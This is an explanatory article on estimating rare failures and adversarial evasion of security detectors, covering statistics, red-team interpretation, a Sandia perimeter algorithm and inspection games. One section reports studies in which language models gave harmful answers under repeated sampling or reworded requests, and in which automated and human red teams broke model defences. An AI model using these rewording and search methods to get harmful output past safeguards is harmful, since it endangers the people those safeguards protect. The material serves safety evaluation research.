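With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 small steps for each, a single round of the method still takes about ten million runs of the network. A computer can do that many runs, but a site can't have people cross a fence ten million times. To use splitting, a site would need a simulator that turned crossings into realistic camera pictures, and the estimate would apply to the simulated crossings rather than real ones.

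Splitting would run forever if there were no failures, so Webb and colleagues have the program report zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. A result of zero therefore means that any failures are estimated to be rarer than the threshold. They warn that the method may be unsuitable against "an explicit and effective adversary", because the adversary's inputs could be rarer than the threshold or have a probability of exactly zero under the test distribution.

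### Estimates without examples

Importance sampling and splitting both work by finding failures, but the probability of failure can sometimes be estimated without finding any. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 apparently random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string chosen in advance. But by treating the output as random, we can estimate that a random input has a one in 2^256 chance of producing that string.

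They looked for a similar approach for language models, which process text in small pieces called tokens. They tested ways to estimate how often random text would make a small model choose a particular next token. To establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a hundred thousand to one in a billion, they used more than four billion random samples for each model and type of text. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. One group of methods used importance sampling. Another recorded the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. This turned 65,536 real records into more than four billion artificial ones.

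Importance sampling did better in these tests, but Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a tester in the field would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated the probability as zero. The method that recombined internal records never did this, but it tended to overestimate.

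Parulekar and Liu added a method of their own, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal numbers instead of its text. Its estimates were more often centred on the truth, and it did best or tied for best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimates did better. A site would probably choose the heavier penalty on underestimates, since underestimating a detector's misses is the more dangerous mistake. Parulekar and Liu's method also samples from a fitted description of the internal numbers, so its estimate can be wrong if that description is wrong.

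Parulekar and Liu also describe work from 2026 that calculates, without sampling, how a distribution of inputs spreads through a network. So far it covers networks with random weights and simple inputs, a setting very different from that of a trained detector.

### When the outcome itself is random

In those experiments, only the input was random. In everyday use, a language model's output is also partly random, so the same request can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. The probability that a fixed request produces a harmful answer corresponds to the probability of missing a fixed strategy, 1 − p(a).

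In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of them when it gave only its single most likely answer, but with 74 per cent at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. To estimate the probability of compliance from fewer samples, they altered the model's internal state to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and reweighted them to reflect the original model's probabilities. The results matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a related method, steering a small story-writing model towards unusually difficult prose and then correcting for the steering.

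Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it was just under one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most effective of the 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for the original wording would therefore have been almost useless for predicting what someone could achieve by trying a few rewordings.

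### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to language models. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record, by studying how the highest recorded floods are distributed.

To forecast rare behaviour, researchers can start with a test set of perhaps a thousand requests, none of which reliably produces the forbidden behaviour, and measure the probability p that each one produces it. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. If the conditions of extreme value theory hold, a plot of these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests with higher scores is roughly a straight line. Researchers can extend the line to forecast the highest p among a hundred thousand requests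 without running them.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the test set contained. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For a detector, the equivalent would be to record the lowest confidence scores among ordinary crossings, which reveal near misses that a count of alarms does not, and forecast how low the scores would go over many more crossings.

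The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model, in which case the test set may be a poor guide to later requests.

### From a failure rate to an adversary's success rate

All these methods estimate how often failures occur when inputs come from a stated distribution. An adversary looking for failures uses each strategy a with frequency R(a) instead of the test frequency Q(a), and the adversary's success rate is the average miss rate under R. The average miss rate under Q, e, limits this success rate only if R is not too different from Q. If the adversary is at most c times as likely as the testers to use any strategy, so that R(a) ≤ cQ(a) for every a, then the success rate is at most c × e. With an e of one in a million and a c of 1,000, it is at most one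 in a thousand. But if the adversary always uses a strategy that makes up a millionth of the tests, c is at least a million, so c × e is at least 1 and no longer restricts the success rate.

The success rate can be calculated if the search itself is known. The simplest search is blind. An adversary with a copy of the detector draws k random inputs from Q, runs the copy on each, and uses the first one it misses. The chance of finding one is

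1 − (1 − e)^k

An adversary who has a copy of the detector can find rare failures by random sampling, just as testers can. If the detector misses one picture in a million, an adversary who tries three million random pictures on the copy has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that it misses. At a thousand pictures a second, the search takes fifty minutes. If the real detector behaves exactly like the copy, the adversary's overall chance of evading it is also 95 per cent, even though its average detection probability is 0.999999.

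There may be no formula for a more skilful search, but testers can run the search and count how often it succeeds. The learned search for humanoid failures needed about 33 attempts to cause a fall. Each attempt used a fresh batch of starting positions, so each had roughly a 3 per cent chance of success. Random attempts on the same controllers caused a fall about once in 110,000. Both failure rates are sound, but they apply to different ways of choosing starting positions.

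When the adversary prepares over many tries and then crosses once, a single trial must include the whole search and the crossing. Testers would start each trial without knowledge from earlier ones, so that the trials are independent. If thirty such trials all ended in detection, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the adversary's success rate is below 0.095. The calculation is the same as for thirty crossings, but this bound covers an adversary who looks for weaknesses, provided the adversary searches in the way tested.

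In their study of harmful requests, Angell and colleagues note that their estimates can cover requests drawn from a particular attack program as well as from ordinary users. Jones and colleagues also study harmful requests, and forecast misuse with requests that a language model wrote for the purpose. Their forecasts therefore already describe an adversary who keeps drawing attempts from that model without learning from earlier ones. They also used the forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous requests on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent when the two results differed by more than a factor of a hundred. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

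A search can find failures so rare that they would never occur by chance, and Jones and colleagues count these as false alarms when the aim is to forecast ordinary use. For a site worried about an intruder, these failures matter most. To estimate their probability, testers have to state how many tries the adversary gets, what the adversary learns from each one, and what program or skill guides the next. The success rate may change if any of these does. An estimate for a searcher with a hundred tries and no view of the confidence scores is of little use for predicting the success of one who has a copy of the detector and time for many more tries.

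## What does a red-team exercise prove when it succeeds, and when it fails?

Few sites could afford thirty complete searches by people who each start from scratch. More often a site hires one red team for a few weeks and receives a list of attempts and their outcomes. Because the team chose its attempts to produce misses, the counts don't mean what they would in an ordinary performance test.

### A strategy that works

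A single successful attempt is weak evidence. Suppose a sensor has a detection probability of 0.95 against each of 100 strategies. A team that tries each one once will get through about five times by luck, and 99.4 per cent of such teams will get through at least once. The team therefore has to repeat the successful strategy in fresh trials and leave the original success out of the count. If the sensor misses all ten repeats, the 95 per cent upper bound on p(a) is

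1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

This reverses the calculation for thirty alarms in thirty trials. The worst-case detection probability also cannot be higher than 0.26, regardless of how the team found the strategy, how many others it had tried, or how likely a real intruder is to think of it.

The team's strategy must belong to the set being assessed. If the team used equipment that the design basis threat excludes, its success is no evidence about the worst case over the strategies in the set. When the team repeats a strategy, it must also hold fixed only the conditions an intruder could control. If a crossing works in one rare combination of wind and light but fails whenever the team tries it again, the exercise has not shown that its detection probability p(a) is low, unless an intruder could wait for those conditions.

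### A search that finds nothing

If the team makes forty attempts and the sensor detects them all, the formula for random trials would give a lower bound of 0.93, but it does not apply here. Suppose there are 1,000 possible strategies and the sensor always misses exactly one. A team that picks forty different strategies at random has a 4 per cent chance of including that one. A team whose members all favour some other way of crossing has no chance, while a team that understands the sensor well might try it early. The worst-case detection probability is zero whichever team runs the test, yet most of the random teams and all of the second kind would report forty detections out of forty.

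How reassuring the failure is depends on the chance f that this team would have found a weakness if the sensor had one. Take a site manager who thought beforehand that a weakness was as likely as not. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the sensor has one is

(1 − f) / (2 − f)

The probability falls from 50 to 9 per cent if f is 0.9, but only to 44 per cent if f is 0.2. The forty detections are the same in both cases, so the manager can't use them to estimate f. To judge it, the manager needs to know who the searchers were, what they knew about the sensor, how long they worked and what the rules forbade. A site could also hide some known weaknesses in a copy of the system and see how many the team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than unintended ones.

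When Nasr and colleagues attacked language-model defences, human participants broke some that a search program had failed to break. Those defences would have looked secure to anyone who had seen only the program's failed attacks.

### Why the hit rate is not a detection probability

The share of a red team's attempts that succeed can depend almost entirely on when the team stops. Suppose a team fails twelve times, finds a reliable strategy on the thirteenth attempt and uses it from then on. Against the same sensor, its success rate is 8 per cent (1 in 13) if it stops at once, 40 per cent if it stops after 20 attempts and 88 per cent if it stops after 100.

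The binomial formula assumes independent trials from a fixed distribution, and an attacker's search meets neither condition. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked how far engineers' methods for measuring reliability could be applied to deliberate attacks on computers. They point out that an attacker doesn't repeat an attack that has failed, so each attempt depends on the ones before it. Some weaknesses are also easy to exploit again after the first success, so breaches cluster. And attackers abandon approaches that seem exhausted and invent new ones that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. They conclude that security never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability estimates depend on.

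### Deliberate Motion Analytics

A current example from the US nuclear industry is Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), a detection algorithm that passed its ordinary tests and then faced a red team. Sandia developed it with a small company, Management Sciences Inc. DMA combines the outputs of sensors such as radar, thermal cameras and lidar (laser distance measurement). It raises an alarm for movement that looks deliberate, but not for rain, foliage or shaking fences.

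Unfiltered sensors produce many nuisance alarms. In *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, a Sandia presentation about small modular reactors (SMRs), Russell (2023) says one radar produced about ten million in some 60 days. He estimated that DMA raised no nuisance alarms on two batches of radar data containing about 1.6 million alarm points. He also estimated that a perimeter built around DMA would cost 40 per cent less than a traditional one, partly because it needs no perimeter lighting or cable trenches. But a filter that discards so many alarms could also discard one caused by an intruder, so its designers have to show that it keeps those.

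Sandia calls DMA artificial intelligence. A later presentation in the same series, *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026), lists its methods as Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking, which keeps several explanations of the data open until one fits best. An engineer can write such methods by hand, so DMA may not be a learned detector, although the video software that feeds it may be. Either way, its alarm depends on the recent history of several sensors, so the result of an untested crossing is harder to predict than it would be for a taut wire.

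In tests beyond a site's fence, people walked, ran, crawled on hands and knees, and crawled on their bellies through the detection zone. DMA detected all 35 crossings of each kind. At 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound on the detection probability for each kind is 0.05^(1/35), or 0.918, which Russell gives as 92 per cent.

Sandia also tested DMA around a simulated small reactor. Russell counts 576 tests, with 408 straight across the perimeter, 120 at corners and 48 on diagonals. In 2023 he had listed 732, mainly because he then counted 192 diagonal tests, and neither presentation explains the difference. He reports that the results exceeded the Department of Energy's requirements for perimeters. Even if DMA had detected the intruder in all 576 tests, the lower bound on its detection probability would be only 0.995 for that mixture of paths and movements.

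Sandia discussed its results with the NRC in July 2024. According to Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, the NRC then asked for a vulnerability assessment to find out whether DMA had any unacceptable weaknesses that the earlier tests had not revealed. Here, "vulnerability assessment" means a search for weaknesses in one detection system, not an analysis of a whole site's defences. In October 2023, Russell was already planning to invite the NRC, reactor licensees and the Department of Energy to run their own attack scenarios.

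Sandia planned to start with baseline tests to check that the sensors and the algorithm were working. Testers would cover each of eleven paths, spaced ten metres apart, once walking, once running and once dragging a 12-inch aluminium sphere, for a total of 33 crossings. The sphere stands in for people who crawl, jump or roll. Russell estimates that it reflects less radar energy than a person crawling on their belly, so it should be harder for radar to detect. Dragging it doesn't test how the video software responds to a person on the ground.

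A team of Sandia's security experts and DMA's developers would then look for weaknesses. They would learn how the sensors and the algorithm work, think up attacks, try them and record the results, repeating this cycle several times. If the developers changed the software in response to the results, Sandia would repeat the baseline tests to check that detection and nuisance alarms had not worsened.

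A team from several agencies would follow the same procedure over about a month in the spring of 2026. Russell considered the NRC's specialists essential. He also hoped for adversary teams from the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense, and for people from other national laboratories, to bring several points of view to the search. Travel money was uncertain, so he proposed that people who could not come suggest attacks by video conference for the DMA team to carry out. That would bring in more ideas, but a skilled intruder learns less from watching someone else perform an attack than from adjusting it in the field.

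Whenever the red team got through, Sandia wanted to know whether a sensor or the algorithm had failed. If one sensor misses an intruder but the others detect him, the combined system still raises an alarm. The worst-case detection probability depends only on the combined result, but the engineers need to know which part failed so they can repair it.

The teams planned to test only physical intrusion, because DMA's code was still in development and not ready for an assessment of its resistance to hacking. If they found nothing, that would be no evidence about attacks on the software. The testbed was also a single piece of ground, and Horowitz expects that differences in terrain, sun and wind around a real site will probably make it necessary to test each segment.

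Outsiders may never learn much from the results. Sandia expected that a list such as "Test 1, detected; Test 2, not detected" would be unclassified, but that adding a description of each test might make it secret. Outsiders would then see a hit rate without the strategies, which is close to worthless for the reasons above. They could not tell whether five misses in fifty came from five different weaknesses, one weakness exploited five times, or luck. Classification also makes repairs harder, because the people at Management Sciences who wrote the code have no security clearances. Russell left open how they could fix a weakness they were not allowed to know about.

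In April 2026 Russell gave June as the completion date. By early September, neither Sandia nor the NRC appeared to have published an outcome. Sandia had planned from the start to restrict even the unclassified part of the report, and money or travel may have delayed the work, so the lack of a published outcome is not evidence of a weakness.

### Effort to first success

A failed search becomes more informative if the searchers record how much effort they spent. Reliability engineers describe a machine by its time to failure, but calendar time is a poor measure of security, since a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues propose replacing time with the attacker's effort, which can include hours of work, money, skill and what the attacker learned beforehand on another system. Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. The probability that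 the system withstands an attack of effort e is then

R(e) = P(E > e)

In the simplest model, the chance of a breach in the next hour of effort doesn't depend on how long the attack has already lasted. If the breach rate is λ per hour, then R(e) = exp(−λe), and the mean effort to a breach is 1/λ. Suppose a red team works for 300 hours without success. Setting exp(−300λ) equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on λ of 0.01 per hour. The site's operators could then claim that a breach takes at least 100 hours of such work on average, and that the site would withstand a 40-hour attack with a probability of at least 0.67. Unlike the forty detections, this result depends on how long the team tried.

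It also depends on the rate being constant, which Littlewood and colleagues had reasons to doubt. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, so the rate should fall as those run out, but they also learn from their failures, which should make it rise. These effects might roughly cancel, though that would need to be tested by experiment. R(e) may also never reach zero, because some systems might withstand unlimited effort.

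The constant rate also makes 300 people who work for an hour each equivalent to one person who works for 300 hours, which Littlewood and colleagues found hard to accept. If the easiest successful attack takes a week of preparation, all 300 visitors will fail, and the site will report the same bound as if an expert had spent two months on the problem.

Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what they did. Twelve pairs of students took part, and the researchers measured effort as each pair's working time, including preparation. Guard, Crossland and colleagues (2004) describe the experiment in *Developing an empirical study of how qualified subjects might be selected for IT security penetration testing*, where they plan a larger one.

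Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divide an attack into three phases. In the first, attackers are still learning and rarely succeed. Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, attribute any early breach to luck. In the second, the standard phase, attackers use known methods and breaches become much more common. The times between these breaches followed an exponential distribution, as a constant breach rate predicts. In the third, attackers have used up the known methods and have to invent their own, and their chance of success falls again.

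That is encouraging for effort as a measure, but only for the middle phase and on little evidence. Guard and colleagues consider twelve pairs too few to generalise from. A gradual change in the rate could have gone undetected in so small a sample, and some students never breached the system. Jonsson and Olovsson had also deliberately excluded professionals, because they wanted to study how ordinary users behave and professionals would already know most of the system's weaknesses.

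A nuclear site has the opposite interest. It has presumably dealt with the standard methods and worries about someone who can invent a new one, so the breach rate from the standard phase is the wrong one to extrapolate. The phases also affect how much a failed search proves. A visiting team with a month at a testbed may spend much of it learning, and those hours should count for less than the later ones. Sandia's briefings on the sensors and the algorithm would shorten the learning phase.

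Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen observe in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security* that attacks involve planning and strategic reasoning, and are hard to describe with a simple random time variable. Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems of modest security, since only those would suffer enough breaches to study, but a nuclear perimeter is far more secure than that.

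### Estimating what the searchers missed

If a red team finds several weaknesses, the pattern of its discoveries gives some indication of how many are left. The simplest tool is a discovery curve, which plots the number of different weaknesses found against effort. Suppose a team finds six in its first week, three in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. The curve has flattened, which may mean that the team has found nearly everything or that it has run out of ideas. If a second team with a different background finds five more in the fifth week, the curve flattened because the first team had run out of ideas.

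Suppose twenty searchers work separately on identical copies of a system, and each stops at the first weakness they find. Good–Turing estimation uses their results to estimate the probability that the next searcher will find a weakness that none of them found.

| Weakness | Searchers who found it |
|---|---|
| A | 8 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 3 |
| D, E, F and G | 1 each |

We can estimate the chance that a twenty-first searcher will report an unknown weakness by checking, for each of the twenty reports, whether the other nineteen already contain its weakness. They do for every report of A, B or C, but not for the four reports of D, E, F and G, so the estimate is 4/20, or 20 per cent. In general, the estimate is the number of weaknesses found exactly once, divided by the number of reports.

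The calculation assumes that the searchers are independent, that they come from the same population as the twenty-first, and that nobody repairs anything in the meantime. It therefore relies on a fixed distribution again, this time over searchers instead of crossings. It cannot predict what a searcher from another population, such as a foreign intelligence service, would find. It also doesn't give the number of unknown weaknesses, because the 20 per cent could belong to one weakness or be split among a hundred.

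Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many weaknesses red teams have missed. If one team finds 12 weaknesses and another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's list. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain.

This works only if the teams are independent and every weakness is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Suppose there are 35 weaknesses, 5 so obvious that both teams always find them and 30 that each team finds with a probability of 0.2. On average, each team will find 11, about 6 of which the other team also finds, and the estimate will be about 20. The obvious weaknesses create most of the overlap and make both teams look more thorough than they are. Teams that divide the work search more thoroughly between them,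 but they cause the opposite error, because their findings hardly overlap and the estimate comes out too high.

Neither method gives an answer when the searchers find no weaknesses, because there is no pattern to analyse. The site can then judge the result only by the searchers' effort and skill.

### Do red teams know too much?

Sandia planned to tell its red teams how the sensors and the algorithm worked, which few intruders would know. Critics of such exercises object that a red team's success then proves little about the adversaries a site will face. A former head of the TSA made a similar complaint about airport red teams.

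The red team's knowledge of the algorithm does not affect the worst-case detection probability. That knowledge helps the team find a strategy, but the sensor responds only to the crossing itself. If the sensor misses a strategy nine times in ten, it will do so for anyone who carries it out in the same way, including someone who found it by accident or bought a description. An assessor can exclude the strategy only by arguing that the stated adversary could not find or perform it.

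The objection is right about forecasts, because an uninformed intruder is less likely to find the strategy and the briefed team's success rate therefore overstates the danger from such people. To measure by how much, a site can send in a second team without the briefing and compare the effort each team needs for its first success. The difference is an estimate of how much secrecy protects the site, for as long as the secret holds.

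Extra knowledge also makes a failed search more reassuring. If a briefed team finds nothing in a month, an outsider with less information and the same time would probably have found nothing either. The lecture slides in Chalmers University of Technology's *Security and dependability* include a measure based on a similar idea, the weakest adversary who can compromise the system. A success by novices is worse news than a success by experts because it means more people could compromise the system.

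Red teams have handicaps too. A real intruder may prepare for years, ignore safety rules or bribe an employee. The runners in Sandia's baseline tests go only "as fast as safe". So a briefed team may miss something that a patient intruder would find, even if the team knows more than any likely intruder.

### Repairs between searches

A site normally repairs a weakness as soon as a red team reports it. The red team's success then no longer shows that the worst-case detection probability is low, because the site has changed the sensor that failed. Evidence may therefore seem not to accumulate from one exercise to the next.

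Software engineers have long tracked reliability by fixing each fault they find and recording how long the program then runs before the next one appears. If these intervals lengthen, a reliability growth model can estimate how much the program has improved. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the search for security weaknesses might be treated the same way, with effort in place of time. If a red team needs 5 hours to find its first weakness, then 12, 30 and 70 hours for the next three, with a repair after each, that is reason to think the system is becoming harder to beat.

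That inference requires the searchers to stay equally good. A team that is getting bored will also take longer to find each weakness, and one that is learning may find weaknesses faster even though the system has improved. The inference also requires that repairs introduce no new weaknesses. Sites can keep every successful strategy and try it again after each change to guard against the return of old faults. They can also leave a copy of the system unrepaired until all the teams have finished, so that they can still count the overlap between the teams' findings.

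Sandia's plan for DMA calls for another round of baseline tests whenever the software changes. These thirty-three walks, runs and drags of a sphere can reveal that a repair has broken something obvious, but the limits of this kind of test are why the NRC asked for a search. Sandia also planned a much larger change, moving DMA from Python, which suits development, to a more robust language such as C++ or Rust. The move is part of a commercialisation that Russell expects to finish in September 2028. If the new code treats sensor data even slightly differently, some strategies that failed against the old version may succeed against the new one, and someone would have to search again to find out.

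## Which detection probabilities hold whatever the adversary chooses?

A red team has to search again after each change because its results depend on what it tries. Some detection probabilities don't depend on what the adversary chooses. They come from a random choice that the defender either hides or makes after the adversary has acted.

Suppose an inspector has 100 sealed containers to check and time to open only 20. Someone has tampered with five of them. If the inspector now draws the 20 by lot, the chance that all five stay closed is

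80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 = 0.32

and the chance of opening at least one of the five is 0.68. The positions of the five containers do not appear in the calculation. Someone who studied the store for a year before choosing them faces the same 0.68 as someone who chose them blindfolded.

An inspector who always opens the first 20 containers on the list would also have a 0.68 chance of catching a tamperer who picks five at random. But that figure depends on the tamperer choosing randomly, and one who learns the inspector's habit can cut it to zero by choosing from the other 80. A sensor's average detection probability has the same weakness.

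In general, let c be the defender's random decision, W(c) the probability of making it, and p(a, c) the detection probability when the adversary uses strategy a against it. Then

guaranteed detection probability = min Σ W(c) p(a, c), over all a in A

where the sum runs over the defender's possible decisions. The formula needs no forecast of the adversary. The weights W(c) also stay true after the adversary has read them, because the defender is the one who carries them out. The adversary's choice must be independent of the draw, which is why the draw has to come later or stay hidden.

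### Safeguards inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors have to assume that a diverter would try to evade them. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that the inspected side might try to make detection less likely by tampering with the items from which an inspector draws a sample.

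Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing to a contest between two players. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, apply random sampling to arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, where any difference between the reported and actual stock is unmistakable. *Inspector Leadership*, a later chapter of their book, describes the model behind much of the book as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the violator's payoff can be the probability of escaping detection. In such a game, the detection probability is the probability of detecting a violator who has chosen the best available strategy.

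The same reasoning lies behind the sample sizes in the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*. The IAEA (2022) calculates the number of items to check as

n = N (1 − β^(1/D))

rounded up, where N is the number of items, β is the acceptable probability of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that a diverter would have to falsify to obtain a stated amount of material. If each of 100 containers holds 2 kilograms and the amount of concern is 10 kilograms, D is 5. The agency's usual low, medium and high levels of detection probability, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, then require 5, 13 and 37 checks.

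The formula uses the smallest number of containers because stealing from more containers makes detection more likely. With 20 checks, a diverter who spread the theft over ten half-emptied containers would face a detection probability of 0.90 instead of 0.68, if the inspector's instrument always detected a half-empty container.

An instrument may miss the loss if the diverter takes only a little from each container. Suppose the diverter takes a tenth of the material from each of 50 containers, and the instrument detects a loss that small only 5 per cent of the time. The inspector will almost certainly select some of those containers, but the overall detection probability falls to about 0.40. The glossary therefore distinguishes the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it, and divides the sample among methods suited to large, partial and very small losses.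 According to the glossary, the achieved detection probability may still be lower than planned. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* describes a simulation that uses realistic measurement errors to estimate the achieved probability for different amounts diverted.

Because the inspector draws containers at random, the diverter cannot lower the chance of detection by choosing which ones to falsify. The inspector still needs a correct detection probability for each way of falsifying a container.

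A guaranteed probability can also show whom an inspection should deter. In a model by Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, a violator gains d if undetected and loses b if caught, while obeying the rules brings neither. Violation does not pay if

(1 − β) b > β d

A detection probability of 0.68 deters a state as long as the gain is less than about 2.1 times the penalty. An inspector can only guess how much the state values the gain and the penalty, so the estimate of deterrence is much less certain than the 0.68.

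*Inspector Leadership* raises doubts about the zero-sum model because both sides want to avoid false alarms and, in practice, the inspected party nearly always obeys the rules. These are good reasons to use a richer model when deciding how much to spend on inspections. They do not affect the 0.68 detection probability, which is already conditional on a violation.

### A game with two configurations

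The same method can work at a perimeter. Suppose a site has a movable camera that can be in only one of two configurations at a time, and an intruder has two approaches.

| | Approach A | Approach B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Configuration 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

If the site always uses the same configuration, an informed intruder takes the approach that configuration covers badly. The highest detection probability the site can guarantee is then 0.40, with configuration 2.

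Now let the site choose at random each night, using configuration 1 with probability q. The detection probability is 0.40 + 0.55q on approach A and 0.90 − 0.60q on approach B. A higher q improves A at the expense of B, so the lower of the two is greatest where they are equal:

0.40 + 0.55q = 0.90 − 0.60q

This gives q = 0.435 and a detection probability of 0.64 on both approaches, so the intruder cannot change that probability by picking one or tossing a coin.

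The site cannot do better with these configurations. An intruder who takes approach A 52 per cent of the time and B otherwise also faces 0.64, whichever configuration the site uses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations always meet in this way. His minimax theorem states that, for any table with finitely many rows and columns,

max over W of min over a of Σ W(c) p(a, c) = min over R of max over c of Σ R(a) p(a, c)

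where R(a) is the probability with which the adversary chooses strategy a. The left side is the highest detection probability that the defender can guarantee against an adversary who knows W. The right side is the lowest to which the adversary can hold a defender who knows R.

Neither side has to predict the other. The site could publish its 43.5 per cent, as long as it hid each night's draw. The site with three routes lacked this protection because its published weights described the intruders' choices, not its own.

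Avenhaus gives an example in which publication helps the inspector. His model looks for equilibria, where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy. If false alarms can occur and the inspector is free to skip inspections, the state sometimes breaks the rules in equilibrium. If the inspector always inspects and credibly announces a suitable false-alarm rate in advance, there is an equilibrium in which the state obeys.

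Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a game-theory program called ARMOR in August 2007. It randomises the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*). The police cannot cover everything at once, and *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) notes that adversaries can watch for patterns and exploit them.

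ARMOR's guarantee is weaker than the guarantee of 0.64 in the example. ARMOR solves a game in which the police commit to probabilities and the attacker then responds, but it allows for several types of attacker with different aims. The best schedule depends on estimates of those aims and of how common each type is, so ARMOR still needs some of the disputed forecasting. Officers can also override the schedule, which is sometimes necessary but could make patrols predictable again.

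A defender can randomise timing as well. Suppose an inspector can make one visit a year, and any violation still undetected is discovered at the end of the year. If the visit is always at mid-year, a violator who starts the next day goes undetected for six months. If the inspector chooses the date at random in the best way, the expected delay before detection is at most 4.4 months, whenever the violation starts. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* covers the problem for any fixed number of visits.

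### How the guarantee can fail

An intruder who can see which configuration is in use takes approach B against configuration 1 and A against configuration 2. The detection probability is then

0.435 × 0.30 + 0.565 × 0.40 = 0.36

which is lower than the 0.40 from leaving configuration 2 on permanently. Randomising did harm here, because the site sometimes used its weaker configuration and gained no surprise in return.

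Avenhaus describes a similar leak on public transport in Munich. In his model, inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a 2-euro ticket and a 60-euro fine, they should check one passenger in thirty, which makes dodging the fare cost as much on average as paying it. The real figures roughly matched this rule. The model also predicts that fines will cover the cost of inspection, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check.

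The guarantee also fails if the table leaves out a strategy. Suppose it omits approach C, which has a detection probability of 0.20 in configuration 1 and 0.50 in configuration 2. Under the old mixture, an intruder who takes C has only a 0.37 chance of being detected. Once the site knows about C, it can recalculate, use configuration 1 only 12 per cent of the time and guarantee a detection probability of 0.46. Someone has to discover C first, so randomising the configuration does not replace a red team's search.

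Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee even if the site draws a new configuration for each one. An intruder who could make three attempts without penalty would get through undetected at least once 74 per cent of the time. Leaving the configuration unchanged between attempts can raise the intruder's chances further. An intruder who tries A and then B succeeds at least once 59 per cent of the time if the site draws again in between, and 67 per cent if it does not. Repeated attempts are less of a risk for a site that stops anyone who sets off an alarm.

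Randomising between configurations doesn't help if they share a weakness. If both detect some approach D with a probability of 0.20, so does every random mixture of them. This could easily happen with two camera models trained on similar pictures, since both may miss the same person. A camera and a microwave link are less likely to share a weakness, because clothing that confuses a camera model doesn't necessarily change how the body disturbs a beam. But a site that can run both at once should normally do that instead of alternating between them.

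### Formal verification

A table of strategies works for two or twenty approaches, but nobody can list every picture that might reach a learned detector. A certificate covers a whole set of pictures by proving that the detector's output is the same for every picture in it.

Formal verification treats a trained network as a long formula and calculates limits on its output. In a simple version, interval bound propagation, a program starts with the range of values that each pixel may take. It calculates the highest and lowest values that each unit in the first layer could produce, and repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible alarm score is above the threshold, every picture within those ranges triggers the alarm.

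Such limits can be too wide. For example, suppose two pixels have values x = 0.6 and y = 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1. One unit calculates u = x + y, another calculates v = y, and the alarm score is u − v. The program limits u and v separately, to 0.7–1.1 and 0.2–0.4, so it calculates a range of 0.3 to 0.9 for the score. But u − v equals x, which lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If the threshold is 0.45, the alarm always sounds, but the program cannot certify this because its lower limit is 0.3.

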